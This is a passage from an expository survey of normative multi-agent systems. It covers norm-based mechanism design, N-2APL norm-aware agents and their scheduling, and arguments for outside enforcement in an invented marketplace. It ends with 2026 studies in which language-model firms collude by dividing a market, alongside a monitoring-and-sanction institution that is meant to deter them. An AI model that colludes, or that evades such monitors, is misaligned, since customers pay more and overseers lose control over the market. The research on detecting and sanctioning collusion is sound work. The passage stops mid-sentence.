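The designer supplies a function f, which assigns to each combination of agents' preferences γ a formula describing the behaviour the designer wants. Let Prefs be the set of combinations that the designer considers possible. A set of norms and sanctions N implements f in Nash equilibria if

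for every γ in Prefs and every Nash equilibrium s of the game with N, the outcome of s satisfies f(γ).

Bulling and Dastani show that checking whether a given N does this is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether any suitable N exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. These classes are at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts from NP and adds alternations of "for all" and "there exists". Checking N requires showing that for all strategies with a bad outcome, there exists an agent who would gain by deviating, which gives the second level. Deciding whether a suitable N exists puts another "there exists" in front, which gives the third. The longer journal article, *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), has results at the same two levels and adds an executable language for specifying environments.

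One weakness of the 2011 definition is that if a game has no Nash equilibrium, every set of norms implements every f, because there is no equilibrium that could have a bad outcome. A designer should therefore check separately that an equilibrium exists.

A sanction can also block an action instead of penalising it. In Bulling and Dastani's example, two players each show heads or tails. Under one preference profile, both gain if the coins differ, which the designer wants to prevent. A counts-as rule makes differing coins a violation, and a sanction rule changes the resulting state. But in their model an action is available only if its immediate result is one of the system's states, and the sanction has replaced that state with another. Showing different coins is therefore no longer a valid combination, and the equilibria are the two in which the coins match. The same would happen with their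 example of a parking fine. Once "parked without paying" has become "parked without paying and fined", a driver with no earlier fine can't park without paying, because no available action leads to the new state.

Bulling and Dastani also acknowledge that their norms are very powerful, because the sanctions can change any fact that agents care about and so get agents to do almost anything. They suggest limiting which facts sanctions can change. A railway, for example, can change a passenger's account balance but not how much the passenger wants to travel.

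The method needs the agents' preferences as input. The designer doesn't have to know which combination of preferences is the true one, but Prefs must include it, and the norms must work for every combination in Prefs. A less certain designer has to include more combinations, which makes it harder to find norms that work. Nash equilibrium also assumes that no agent misjudges what the others will do.

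Suppose Prefs also includes a type of passenger whose employer pays all fines and whose preference list is just ((◇`in_train`, 1), (⊤, 0)). No fine deters this passenger, however large the fine or good the inspectors. The gate still works, because the proof that nobody can board without a ticket does not depend on what passengers want.

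## Norm-aware agents: deciding whether to obey

A passenger whose employer pays all fines still takes the fine into account, which many agents can't do. In the Maude test by Aştefănoaei and colleagues, the passenger had a fixed plan of entering and boarding. The organization recorded a fine after the first step, but nothing in the passenger's program referred to it, so a much larger fine would not have changed its behaviour.

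A sanction can change what an agent does only if the agent knows about it before acting, can rank it against its own goals, and has another action available. A 2APL programmer could write this reasoning by hand, but every norm would need its own rules, and 2APL has no constructs for deadlines or priorities. Alechina, Dastani and Logan built the reasoning into N-2APL in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012). A norm-aware agent can break a norm and accept the sanction if obeying would prevent it from doing something more important. In one of their examples, an agent that has promised to review papers for a conference will lose reputation if it is late, but it may still miss the deadline because of a family emergency.

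### Obligations become goals, and prohibitions filter plans

When the organization creates a norm instance, it sends the agent an event. With times in hours from now, an agent that plans Ana's day might receive:

`obligation(ana, review(547), 10, blacklisted(ana))`

The agent adds `review(547) : 10` to its goals, meaning the review should be done by hour 10. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the sanction, `blacklisted(ana)`. Alechina and colleagues don't assume that the agent wants the review for its own sake, so only a harsher sanction makes the goal more important.

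The agent then looks for a plan, as in 2APL, but each PG-rule now also states how long its plan takes:

`review(547) <- has(547) | [read(547); write(547); upload(547)] : 4`

The language assumes that this duration is fixed and known in advance. Square brackets still mark an atomic plan, but in N-2APL they prevent only other atomic plans from running between its steps. The agent can't review two papers at once, but it can take a train and eat a sandwich while reviewing one.

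A prohibition doesn't become a goal. Suppose Ana must not share the papers she reviews:

`prohibition(ana, shared(547), reprimanded(ana))`

The agent compares this with effects(π), the set of facts that the external actions in a plan π can bring about. If `shared(547)` is in the set, the plan violates the prohibition, and the agent drops the plan if avoiding the reprimand matters more than the plan's goal. Because the set covers every action in the plan's text, a plan that shares the paper only under some unlikely condition also counts as violating the prohibition.

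### Feasible and preference-maximal sets

The agent usually can't do everything, so it has to choose a set of plans that fit together. For a plan π, let ne(π) be its next start time, et(π) its total duration, ex(π) the time it has already run, and dl(π) its deadline. A set of plans is feasible if:

1. every plan can finish in time, so ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π);
2. no two atomic plans overlap;
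3. no atomic plan interrupts another that is already running and whose deadline has not passed.

Now let Π be all the candidate plans and Δ the prohibitions. A subset Γ of Π is preference-maximal if it is feasible and at least one of these excuses applies to every plan π outside it:

- π cannot meet its deadline even on its own.
- π does not fit together with some plans in Γ that all have the same priority as π or a higher one.
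- π violates a prohibition in Δ with the same priority as π or a higher one.

For example, the agent may not skip an important review to make room for two trivial errands. But as printed, the definition restricts only which plans the agent may leave out, so a set that includes a plan violating the most important prohibition can still satisfy it. The scheduling algorithm removes such plans.

### The scheduling algorithm on a small example

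The algorithm goes through the candidate plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It first checks prohibitions and rejects π unless

pr(π) ≥ max {pr(p) | p ∈ effects(π) ∩ Δ},

where pr is the priority. It accepts a non-atomic plan if the plan can finish by its deadline when started now. It inserts an atomic plan among the atomic plans already accepted, in order of deadline, and keeps it only if all of them still finish on time. Ordering by deadline is safe because, if any order of these plans works, that one does.

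Suppose Ana's agent has the six plans below. A higher number means a higher priority, and avoiding the reprimand for sharing a paper has priority 5.

| Plan | Priority | Hours needed | Deadline | Atomic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | 7 | 3 | 4 | Yes | Hours 0 to 3 |
| Write the conference review | 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes | Hours 5 to 9 |
| Write a workshop review | 4 | 4 | 9 | Yes | Dropped |
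| Prepare slides | 3 | 2 | 9 | Yes | Hours 3 to 5 |
| Get a second opinion by sharing the paper | 2 | 1 | 8 | No | Dropped |
| Run an experiment on a server | 1 | 6 | 8 | No | Hours 0 to 6 |

The algorithm schedules the emergency first and initially puts the conference review after it, from hour 3 to hour 7. The workshop review has an earlier deadline than the conference review, so the algorithm tries to put it between the two. The conference review would then end at hour 11, an hour late, so the algorithm rejects the workshop review. The slides also have an earlier deadline, but they take only two hours, so the conference review can start at hour 5 instead and still finish on time. The agent drops the second opinion because its priority of 2 is below 5. The experiment can run alongside everything else.

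The printed algorithm needs a correction because it postpones the accepted plans before testing whether the new plan fits, and doesn't move them back if the test fails. In the example, the conference review would still start at hour 7 after the workshop review was rejected, and scheduling the slides would delay it to hour 9. It would then end at hour 13, three hours late, unless the agent rescheduled in the meantime. The test doesn't detect this because it adds up durations instead of using the stored start times.

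The agent also abandons a review once it can no longer finish it on time, since it will be sanctioned anyway. A conference would often rather have a late review than none, but to get one, the organization would need a second obligation with a later deadline and a further sanction.

### Social and selfish agents

The priorities in the table mix Ana's own goals with sanctions. Alechina and colleagues describe two extreme types of agent. A social agent ranks all its obligations above its goals, and a selfish agent does the reverse. This distinction follows BOID, an earlier architecture that ranks beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires against each other.

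If Ana's agent were social, it would write the workshop review in hours 0 to 4, prepare the slides in hours 4 to 6 and write the conference review in hours 6 to 10, leaving no time for the family emergency. A selfish agent would deal with the emergency, prepare the slides and share the confidential paper to get a second opinion. It would still write the conference review, but only because it would have time left over.

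A social agent fulfils every obligation if it has plans for them that fit together. In the worst case, a selfish agent incurs every sanction in the system. It ranks every goal above every sanction, so a harsher sanction can only change which obligations it fulfils in the time its goals leave free.

### Many small fines never outweigh one important goal

N-2APL ranks goals and sanctions on an ordinal scale. An agent always prefers achieving one higher-priority goal to achieving any number of lower-priority goals or avoiding any number of lower-priority sanctions. The algorithm therefore compares a plan's priority only with that of the most important prohibition it violates. A plan of priority 6 passes this test even if it violates fifty prohibitions of priority 5.

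In the expected-cost calculation for the train ticket, every increase in the fine makes evasion less attractive, but with an ordinal ranking, a larger fine matters only if it moves the sanction past something else in the agent's order. The algorithm also doesn't consider the chance of being caught. For an agent to take into account that inspectors will probably miss most violations, the programmer must rank the fine lower beforehand.

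The ranking suits cases where nobody can say how many workshop reviews are worth one conference review, which is the reason Alechina and colleagues give for not adding sanctions up. It is a poor fit for money. Suppose an agent can spend ten hours either achieving a goal worth 10 euros or avoiding two fines of 6 euros each. An N-2APL agent that ranks the goal above each fine pursues the goal and ends up 2 euros worse off than an agent that adds up the amounts and avoids the fines.

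Other designs use numerical costs. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), every norm n has a penalty cost c(n), and a norm that comes into force several times produces a separate instance each time. These costs can be added up, but doing so makes the best choice harder to compute.

### What makes the decision computable

Alechina and colleagues call a feasible set of plans optimal if it has the greatest total value or, when priorities are ordinal, the most high-priority plans. Finding an optimal schedule is NP-complete. If all plans have the same deadline and numerical priorities, it amounts to the 0-1 knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size. A perfectly rational agent therefore cannot have an efficient decision procedure unless P = NP.

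The N-2APL algorithm instead finds a preference-maximal set, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans. The paper shows that such a set may not be optimal, using three atomic plans of equal priority. The first is incompatible with each of the other two, which are compatible with each other. To put numbers on this example, suppose that all three have a deadline of hour 4, and that the first takes four hours and the others two each. The optimal set contains the two short plans. But the long plan alone is also preference-maximal, because each short plan conflicts with a plan of the same priority. If the algorithm considers the long plan first, the agent fulfils one obligation and incurs two sanctions, when it could have fulfilled two and incurred one.

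On an ordinal scale, this loss can occur only when plans have the same priority. Without ties, accepting plans from highest to lowest priority gives the optimal set, because no combination of lower-priority plans can make up for losing a higher-priority one. A programmer can therefore avoid the problem by giving every plan a different priority, although this may mean ranking one plan above another when nobody prefers it.

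The efficient algorithm also depends on several restrictions in the language. Alechina and colleagues prove that without them an agent either loses even this weaker form of rationality or can no longer decide efficiently:

| Change to the language | Why it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions can end at a set time | A plan may become legal later, so the agent has to schedule plans with both earliest start times and deadlines, a strongly NP-complete problem |
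| A plan can contain atomic parts | Each atomic part has to wait for the steps before it, which leads to the same problem if the agent knows how long every part takes; if not, the agent may commit to plans it later has to drop |
| Atomic plans exclude all other plans, as in 2APL | The agent has to divide the other plans into groups that run between the atomic ones, an NP-hard problem |
| External actions take turns instead of running in parallel | A plan's duration depends on which other plans are running |

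The first row shows why prohibitions never end in the combined 2OPL and N-2APL system. If Ana could start sharing papers at hour 6, her agent might get its second opinion legally by waiting. With many plans and expiry times, the agent would have to search a large number of possible arrangements.

These proofs concern worst cases. An agent with six plans could try all 64 subsets. The restrictions matter for agents that have many plans and must decide quickly, but each restriction makes the language less able to describe ordinary rules.

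### A truck that accepts a fine

The 2012 paper defined N-2APL but did not include an implementation. Dybalova and colleagues built the first one in 2013 and connected it to 2OPL through the tuple space. In GeoSense, for example, a coordinator places a coin for a pursuer. The organization reads the new fact and writes an obligation into the tuple space, which notifies the pursuer's agent. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal and, if the goal fits into its schedule, goes to the coin and takes a reading. The designers preferred this arrangement to direct messages because it made other software, such as the game's server, easier to connect.

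The program for the truck contains these preferences:

```
at(2,2) -> 3
reduce_score(truck, 500) -> 4
dropLoad -> 5
```

In this implementation, a lower number means a higher priority. The truck's top priority is to reach position (2,2) within two minutes. Its second is to avoid losing 500 points for entering a forbidden area, and its third is to drop part of its radioactive load to confuse the pursuers. So the truck will enter the forbidden area if it has to in order to reach (2,2), but not to drop its load.

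Because the ranking is ordinal, the truck can accept sanctions that add up to more points than it has. It starts with 1,000 points. If its route crosses three forbidden squares and each counts separately, it loses 1,500. It takes the route anyway because no single sanction ranks above the goal.

The algorithm also does not ensure that the truck breaks the rule only when necessary. Suppose its program has one plan for a shortcut through the forbidden area and another for a legal detour, both fast enough. Both plans serve the same goal, so they have the same priority, and both pass the test for prohibitions, so the algorithm does not favour the detour. The programmer has to build that preference into the route-finding or the conditions of the PG-rules.

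*Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) describes two further gaps between the language and the software. The program must list every possible sanction in advance, so an agent can receive a new norm at runtime but can't weigh a kind of sanction that its programmer never ranked. The software also detects a prohibited state only while a plan is running, not when it schedules the plan. This undermines the prohibition filter's main purpose, which is to let an agent decide before it commits to a plan.

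The GeoSense work shows that the two languages can run together and that programmers can express the rules of a real game as norms. It doesn't show whether norm-aware agents play better or how quickly they decide. The 2013 paper doesn't compare performance, and Dybalova's evaluation of this stage reported only that the rules could be written as norms and that software agents played a virtual game. She then gave up GeoSense because GPS errors were so common that rules about locations would have confused everyone.

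Dybalova moved to Colored Trails for experiments with people. In this board game, players trade coloured chips to cross squares of the same colour. Norms helped coordinate the mixed teams, but penalties with priorities did not work on the human players as they did on the agents. Some difficulties were practical. One participant noticed an obligation only after its deadline had passed. Another had to finish on a white square despite a penalty for entering white squares, and lost half their score. An N-2APL agent has a procedure for such a conflict, but the person had to improvise. She suggests giving people explanations along with their goals and using sanctions sparingly.

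### Agents that have already decided to comply

Other researchers concentrated on how an agent obeys norms and left out the decision whether to obey. In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck extended AgentSpeak(L), the language on which Jason is based, so that agents could adopt new norms at runtime. The agent selects plans that fulfil its obligations and suppresses plans that would violate its prohibitions. As Alechina and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the norms don't conflict, and it doesn't account for sanctions or for whether the plans can all meet their deadlines. Ana's agent would adopt both reviews and have no way to choose between them.

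van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, also start after the agent has decided to comply, but they ask when compliance is possible at all. They write norms as temporal rules about an agent's current or next action. At each step, the agent follows its own program if that is compatible with the norms. If not, it can take any other action that complies, including waiting. It stops only if no action complies.

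An agent that stops is weakly compliant because it never takes a forbidden step. In one example, a patient's family wants a care robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and a physician wants it to hold a device as soon as asked. If both happen at once, the robot can stop and be weakly compliant, even though it meets neither request. Strong compliance rules this out by requiring every step of an endless run to satisfy the norms.

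Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict, where the norms require an impossible action, two actions at once, or an action they also forbid. They also identify sets of norms that any agent can obey. A set that only forbids particular next actions is safe, since the agent can always wait. A set of duties to act is safe if each duty arises only when the action is possible and no two arise together. The robot's two norms fail the second condition.

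An N-2APL agent in the robot's place would compare the sanctions and satisfy either the family or the physician. That is more useful than stopping, but it depends on someone having ranked the two sanctions sensibly. With the 2015 approach, a designer can instead detect the conflict before any agent has to choose. A designer could combine the two methods, using the 2015 approach to find avoidable conflicts in advance and N-2APL to handle those that remain.

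### Adding norms to an unmodified agent language

N-2APL required changes to the 2APL interpreter. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) brought its approach to Jason, with agents that can recognize previously unknown norms at runtime, but it also required extending the language. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues) avoids such extensions by translating each norm into an ordinary goal with up to three plans: one that complies with the norm, one that knowingly violates it, and one for agents to which it doesn't apply.

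One example is a commuter who needs a ticket for public transport. The ticket has a cost of 1 and the fine an anticipated cost of 1.5, which already allows for the chance of not being caught. Each agent multiplies the ticket's cost by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for a public good. An agent with a factor of 0.5 counts the ticket as 0.5 and buys it, while an agent with a factor of 2 counts it as 2 and risks the fine. If driving costs less than either option, the agent takes the car.

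Winikoff and colleagues say that N-2APL agents can deliberately violate norms, but can't add steps to a plan in order to comply or choose a different plan because of a norm. The criticism about adding steps is a little harsh, since an N-2APL agent can adopt "have a ticket" as a separate goal. But the deadline for that goal has to be a clock time, so the agent can't set it as "just before boarding".

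Their own method has trouble with prohibitions on states, such as being on the train without a ticket, because agents written in ordinary BDI languages can't predict whether a plan will lead to a prohibited state. They suggest prohibiting the action of boarding without a ticket instead. N-2APL handles such states by having programmers list the effects of each action. In either case, the agent's own developer has to do the work, and an organization that admits agents written by strangers can't count on that.

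## The argument for enforcing rules outside the agent

The case for enforcing rules from outside is spread over many papers on normative systems. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The organization does not know the agents' internals, or cannot rely on them.
2. Every act that matters passes through the organization or is visible to it.
3. A programmer can write what is wanted as conditions on observable facts.
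4. The organization's responses either block the act or matter to the agent.
5. The organization is reliable, and so is whoever may change its rules.

Therefore, an organization can uphold rules without anyone building them into the agents.

This conclusion is only that outside enforcement is possible. People often confuse it with two stronger claims, that outside enforcement is sufficient and that it is better than building norms into the agents. The premise about unknown internals makes this confusion more likely. If nobody can inspect the agents, outside enforcement may be the only method left, but whether it works depends on the other four premises.

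As a test case, this section uses an invented online marketplace where software agents from many developers buy and sell for their owners, and sellers must ship within three days of payment.

### Agents that nobody can inspect

*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) lists the conditions under which a regulated multi-agent system is useful. The agents decide for themselves whether to observe norms, the system can't control their motives, they may be malicious or incompetent, and they come and go at will. The marketplace meets all these conditions, but not every system does. Boella, Grossi and van der Torre's 2008 tutorial slides cite KAoS as a closed system, which can access its agents' mental states and change goals that don't comply. Outside enforcement could still work in such a system, but there would be less reason to use it.

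A more serious objection is that a regulator who knows nothing about the agents cannot know what will deter them. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum first assume that an institution has no access to agents' internal states, but later concede that designing sanctions requires assumptions about those states. Lawmakers can assume that most people dislike prison and fines, but a program avoids only what its developer made it avoid. Simple agents have no concept of a sanction and treat it like any other reaction from the environment. A more capable agent can switch to another plan or goal when a sanction interferes with its current one. A norm-aware agent that breaks a rule has probably decided beforehand to accept the sanction.

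The best reply is to penalize the agent's owner. As Noriega and colleagues point out, agents in commerce usually represent people or companies, who bear the consequences, just as a business owner is answerable for a tax filing that an accountant prepared. A fine can then work even if the program ignores it, because the owner can reprogram or withdraw the agent. The regulator still has to assume that owners dislike losing money, but this is much safer than any assumption about unknown code. However, the method is slow, so an agent can do a lot of damage before its owner looks at the account.

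### Acts out of sight

The marketplace processes every bid, but two buyers' agents can agree by private message not to bid against each other, and the organization records only a low price. The bids also travel over equipment that someone else runs. Noriega and colleagues give the example of eBay, which controls the software for creating auctions and submitting bids but not the underlying computers and networks. If a network delays a bid, it can appear late even though the buyer sent it on time.

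They also note that an agent that has fulfilled an obligation often has an interest in making this known, whereas detecting breaches of a prohibition takes pervasive monitoring. A designer can therefore turn a prohibition into an obligation to supply evidence. For example, enforcing a ban on counterfeit goods would require inspectors in every warehouse. If sellers must instead upload a certificate of origin for each item, the organization only has to check the certificates, though sellers may forge them.

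Agents could also report violations. Grossi and colleagues warn that the institution must then verify the reports, which calls for something like a tribunal. If a buyer reports a missing parcel, the seller may never have shipped it, the carrier may have lost it, or the buyer may be lying. 2OPL applies a sanction as soon as the relevant facts hold, so the programmer would have to write the tribunal's procedure as further norms or let an agent decide the case.

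These methods let the organization observe more, but none of them reveals a private agreement that both parties want to hide. The marketplace can therefore enforce its payment rules far more reliably than a rule against collusion.

### Obeying the letter of a rule

Norms usually start out abstract. Grossi and Dignum explain in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions* that abstraction lets norms cover many situations over a long time without changes, but leaves out details that an implementation needs. For the marketplace, "ship promptly" might become an obligation to bring about `marked_shipped(O)` for each order O within three days.

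A seller can fulfil this obligation by printing a label, marking the order as shipped and leaving the parcel on a shelf for a week. The organization finds no violation, but it fines a more honest seller who ships on the fourth day and marks the order as shipped then.

The designer could make the norm depend on the buyer's confirmation instead, but then a dishonest buyer can keep the goods and deny receiving them. The slides by Boella and colleagues show how an escrow service, which holds the money during a sale, deals with a related problem. The buyer pays the service, which tells the seller to ship. The service pays the seller when the buyer accepts the goods or when an inspection period of a few days runs out, so a buyer can't hold up the payment forever by saying nothing. The seller may still fail to ship, and somebody has to settle disputes.

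Such repairs help only if the rule addresses the right problem. Noriega and colleagues mention mWater, a system for trading water rights, where prices are easy to regulate but the real problems are a shortage of water and conflicts over how buyers use their rights. Every agent could obey the pricing rules without easing either problem. In automated trading, agents with equivalent bidding algorithms can also tie endlessly without breaking a rule.

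Revising the norms is a partial answer. The marketplace can close a loophole after discovering it, but sellers profit until then, and the change rules of 2010 cover only circumstances that the programmer foresaw. In his own part of the chapter, Pablo Noriega suggests building some ambiguity into the norm, as legal systems do, and letting enforcers interpret it. In 2OPL, a referee could add the fact `ruled_unfair(S)` about seller S, and a sanction could follow from that. The condition is then an observable fact again, but the referee has to make the difficult judgement, so the rule works only as well as the person or program interpreting it.

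An organization therefore enforces a rule as someone wrote it. The wording of "no payout before the inspection period ends or the buyer accepts" closely matches its purpose, but the two can differ widely for a rule like "treat customers fairly".

### Leaving, returning and not caring

Boella and colleagues define an attacker as an agent that tries to profit from a violation because it goes undetected, has no sanction or carries a sanction smaller than the gain. An agent that can change its name can also avoid sanctions by rejoining under a new one. Suppose a seller takes 200 euros, ships nothing and is banned. If a new account costs 5 euros, the seller loses only that amount and the old account's reputation. Any unpaid fine stays under the old name, and none of the organization's facts connect it to the new one.

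Noriega and colleagues call identification a prerequisite for regulating anyone. Giving every agent an account is trivial, but tying accounts to people or companies is not. The marketplace could use the guard of the seller role for this. With P for the owner and S for the agent, the guard could require:

`verified(P) and not banned(P) and deposit(S, D)`

The organization must then record sanctions against P as well as S, or the second condition will never exclude anyone.

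The deposit D matters when verification fails. Grossi and colleagues suggest that an institution could collect deposits from agents when they enter and use them to pay fines and bills. Noriega and colleagues add that a system may let agents leave only if they have no pending obligations. An organization can't make a program keep responding, but it can hold the deposit until the last order is settled.

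The deterrence calculation for train fines applies here too. If a seller gains 200 euros by cheating and risks only the deposit, and the marketplace catches 80% of cheats, the deposit must exceed 200 / 0.8 = 250 euros. But a seller who can collect payment for 30 such orders before the first complaint arrives gains 6,000 euros, so the deposit would have to exceed 6,000 euros even if the marketplace caught every cheat. Few honest newcomers could afford that. The marketplace would do better to limit new sellers to one open order at a time, or to hold payments in escrow so that sellers who don't ship aren't paid.

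No deposit, however large, can undo some harms. If a seller publishes a buyer's home address, money may compensate the buyer but cannot make the address private again. The marketplace can't block the publication, because it happens on another website, but it can withhold the address from the seller and give it only to the carrier. To prevent irreversible harm, an organization has to find an earlier step that it controls and block that step.

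Blocking harm at an earlier step can be burdensome. In an example from Grossi and colleagues, a postal service could rule out deliveries of damaged goods if the deliverer waited for each addressee to open the parcel and confirm its condition, but deliveries would be much slower and somebody would always have to be at home. If the organization controls no step leading to the harm, it can only make the harm less likely. The premise that its responses either block the act or matter to the agent is then false for an agent that doesn't care about the penalty.

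### Who controls the controllers?

Boella and colleagues ask this question about taxes. The tax office ought to search for evasion and pursue the evaders it finds, but it can neglect these duties, like the conference chair who forgets to reprimand a late reviewer. Grossi and colleagues express the problem in a formula:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

S is the set of norms to implement, Regiment(S) is the set of those that the system regiments, and Enforce(X) is the norms in X plus further norms for checking and reacting. Unless the system regiments every norm in S, the result is another set of norms that somebody has to implement.

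In their solution for electronic institutions, the designer programs the enforcers, so one level of enforcement is enough. They add in a footnote that this could change if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. 2OPL relies on the same solution.

This deals with an enforcer that disobeys its instructions, but not with instructions that are wrong. The deadlocks and repeated fines in the station program all happened because the interpreter followed the transition rule exactly. The owner may also be dishonest. A marketplace that sells its own products could add `not house_brand(S)` to the condition of the shipping norm, so that the interpreter never fines the marketplace for its own late deliveries.

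Controlling an organization's program can give someone more power than controlling its laws. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2020), in *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem*, distinguish legal norms, which concern what ought to be and can be violated, from the rules of an infrastructure, which concern what is possible. A seller can break an unfair shipping rule and contest the fine, but not if the organization blocks the action. The authority to write blocking rules therefore needs closer supervision than the authority to set fines.

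One argument for enforcing rules outside the agents is that one program is easier to check than thousands of agents. If the marketplace publishes its rules, sellers can read the exemption for house brands, and a programmer can prove properties of the rules. Publication helps only if the marketplace runs the program it publishes. Boella and colleagues' escrow example has a similar condition: the seller gets either the money or the goods back, provided the escrow service is trustworthy. Users still have to trust someone, but they can focus their scrutiny on one party.

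Concentration also creates a single point of failure. An outage stops all trade if the marketplace executes every payment. If it only observes payments that agents make elsewhere, trade continues but violations may go unpunished. Several smaller organizations would limit the damage. Amit Chopra, in his section of *Regulated MAS*, goes further, proposing applications in which each participant keeps its own view of who owes what to whom, without a central computer. A buyer and seller could then disagree about whether an order was paid for, leaving no agreed facts on which to base an automatic sanction.

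### Norms that people hold themselves

Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist in Rome, argues in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013) that a norm is supposed to give people a new goal, which they ideally pursue because they recognize the norm's authority. He rejects the view that norms work mainly through sanctions. To illustrate why motives matter, he describes a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to another passenger's seat, though there is no official rule. If the passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat, but he hasn't acknowledged her right. Castelfranchi had already examined this kind of informal order, which people maintain among themselves, in *Formalising the informal?* (2003).

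This account of what norms are does not refute the argument for outside enforcement, because a railway that only wants passengers to have tickets can succeed whatever their motives. Castelfranchi's practical claims matter more here. He considers internal control better at detecting violations and more certain to punish them, because people can hardly hide from themselves. He also says it takes fewer of society's resources and makes authority more stable. People who have adopted a norm also expect others to follow it and blame those who don't, which spreads the work of enforcement. He sees even punishment as mainly a message that the act was wrong, meant to teach people to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

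These are theoretical claims without measurements, but a simple calculation makes the point about cost plausible. Suppose the marketplace can investigate 100 complaints a day, every cheated buyer complains, and a seller gains 20 euros by cheating on an order. If sellers cheat on 100 orders a day, the marketplace investigates them all, and any fine above 20 euros deters cheating. If they cheat on 2,000, it investigates one in 20, and the fine has to exceed 400 euros. Where detection needs investigators, outside enforcement works best when most participants would behave well anyway. The 2008 language avoids this problem only because its organization detects every violation automatically.

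It is less clear that Castelfranchi's solution carries over to software. People can't easily switch off guilt and self-reproach, but an owner can delete a norm from an agent's program without the marketplace knowing. Grossi and colleagues say probation would be pointless for most agents because the agents wouldn't take it as a warning. But they accept that if most norm-aware agents try to comply, an institution can use milder sanctions, such as fines instead of bans.

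Castelfranchi himself describes a danger of internalized norms. A child brushes his teeth to please his mother, without understanding tooth decay. Citizens often obey in the same way, and cannot tell whether a norm serves the common good or the interests of the people who wrote it. An agent that obeys only to avoid a fine can at least break a bad rule and pay. As agents internalize the rules more thoroughly, more depends on the honesty of whoever writes them.

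### Possible, sufficient or better

The argument succeeds for some rules. If the marketplace is reliable, it can guarantee that no seller is paid early, whatever the agents are like, because it holds the money and records both the buyer's acceptance and the end of the inspection period.

The argument does not show that outside enforcement is sufficient. The same marketplace needs sellers to describe their goods honestly, ship them and not collude, and its program can't make them do any of this by itself. For that, the marketplace depends on owners who care about money or reputation, on informants and referees, and on many participants who wouldn't cheat even if they could.

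Whether enforcing norms from outside is better than building them into the agents depends mostly on who writes the agents. A company that writes them all can build the rules in and avoid having to monitor them, but a marketplace open to strangers can't. Noriega and colleagues also limit the case for regulation to repeated activities in a shared setting, since it isn't worth setting up for a single encounter.

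Very strict outside control also makes it harder for agents to show that they can be trusted. Grossi and colleagues compare electronic chess, where illegal moves are impossible, with a live game, where the referee might miss one. Players can earn their opponent's trust by following the rules only in the live game, where they could have broken them. Grossi and colleagues suggest a reputation score that rises as players commit fewer violations, which tournaments could use to decide whom to admit. Similarly, the marketplace could lower the deposit for sellers who have had chances to cheat and haven't taken them.

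The two approaches can also support each other without anyone inspecting an agent's code. If the marketplace fines owners for late shipments, an owner has a reason to use a norm-aware agent, one that turns down an order it can't ship within three days.

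## Experiments with language-model agents under external rules

A norm-aware seller weighs a fine against its goals using a ranking that a programmer has written down. Agents built on large language models have no such ranking. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it acts by generating text, such as an order or a command. Even its developers can't tell from its code what it will do, which fits the premise that an organization cannot rely on the agents' internals. Experiments can partly settle whether the other premises hold for such agents, and several groups published tests in 2026.

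*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit, machine-readable norms of classic multi-agent systems with language-model agents' norms, which are mostly sentences in the prompt (the text a model receives before it acts) and tendencies acquired in training. Experiments first need to test whether stating a norm in the prompt is enough to make an agent follow it.

### Two firms that divide a market

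*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can't communicate, but each sees the last 30 rounds and keeps notes for itself. Lin and others had found in 2024 that language models in this position divide the market between them without being told to.

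In that earlier experiment, the firms could earn more if each made only the product that cost it less. Each product's price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of that product. For example, firm 1 might make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 instead of about 63.

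The study compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. In the third, an organization, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call an institution, monitored the market and imposed sanctions. The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against itself and against each of the other two. Each of these six pairings had five runs in each of three batches, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

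In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain why they work on the models' environment. They argue that training cannot guarantee how a capable model will behave in use, and that agents that seem well behaved alone can still collude. They conclude that designers should also make compliance the agent's most profitable choice.

### The governance graph and 2OPL

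The organization's rules form a governance graph. Each firm is in one of five states (Active, Warning, Fined, Suspended or Credited), and the graph lists the permitted transitions between them. Before the first round, the organization issues a machine-readable manifest that contains the graph, the size of the fines and the procedure for selecting transitions.

Two programs then run the organization. The Oracle uses fixed thresholds, without a language model, to look for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. If it finds them, it opens a case, and the procedure in the manifest selects a transition, such as from Active to Warning. The Controller checks that the manifest permits this transition, carries it out and records it in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Each firm's next prompt includes its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

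A firm that continues after a warning loses 35% of its profits for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. Suspension sets the firm's output to zero for a fixed time. A firm that improves for two rounds earns a credit, which lowers the fine by one level.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the Utrecht languages:

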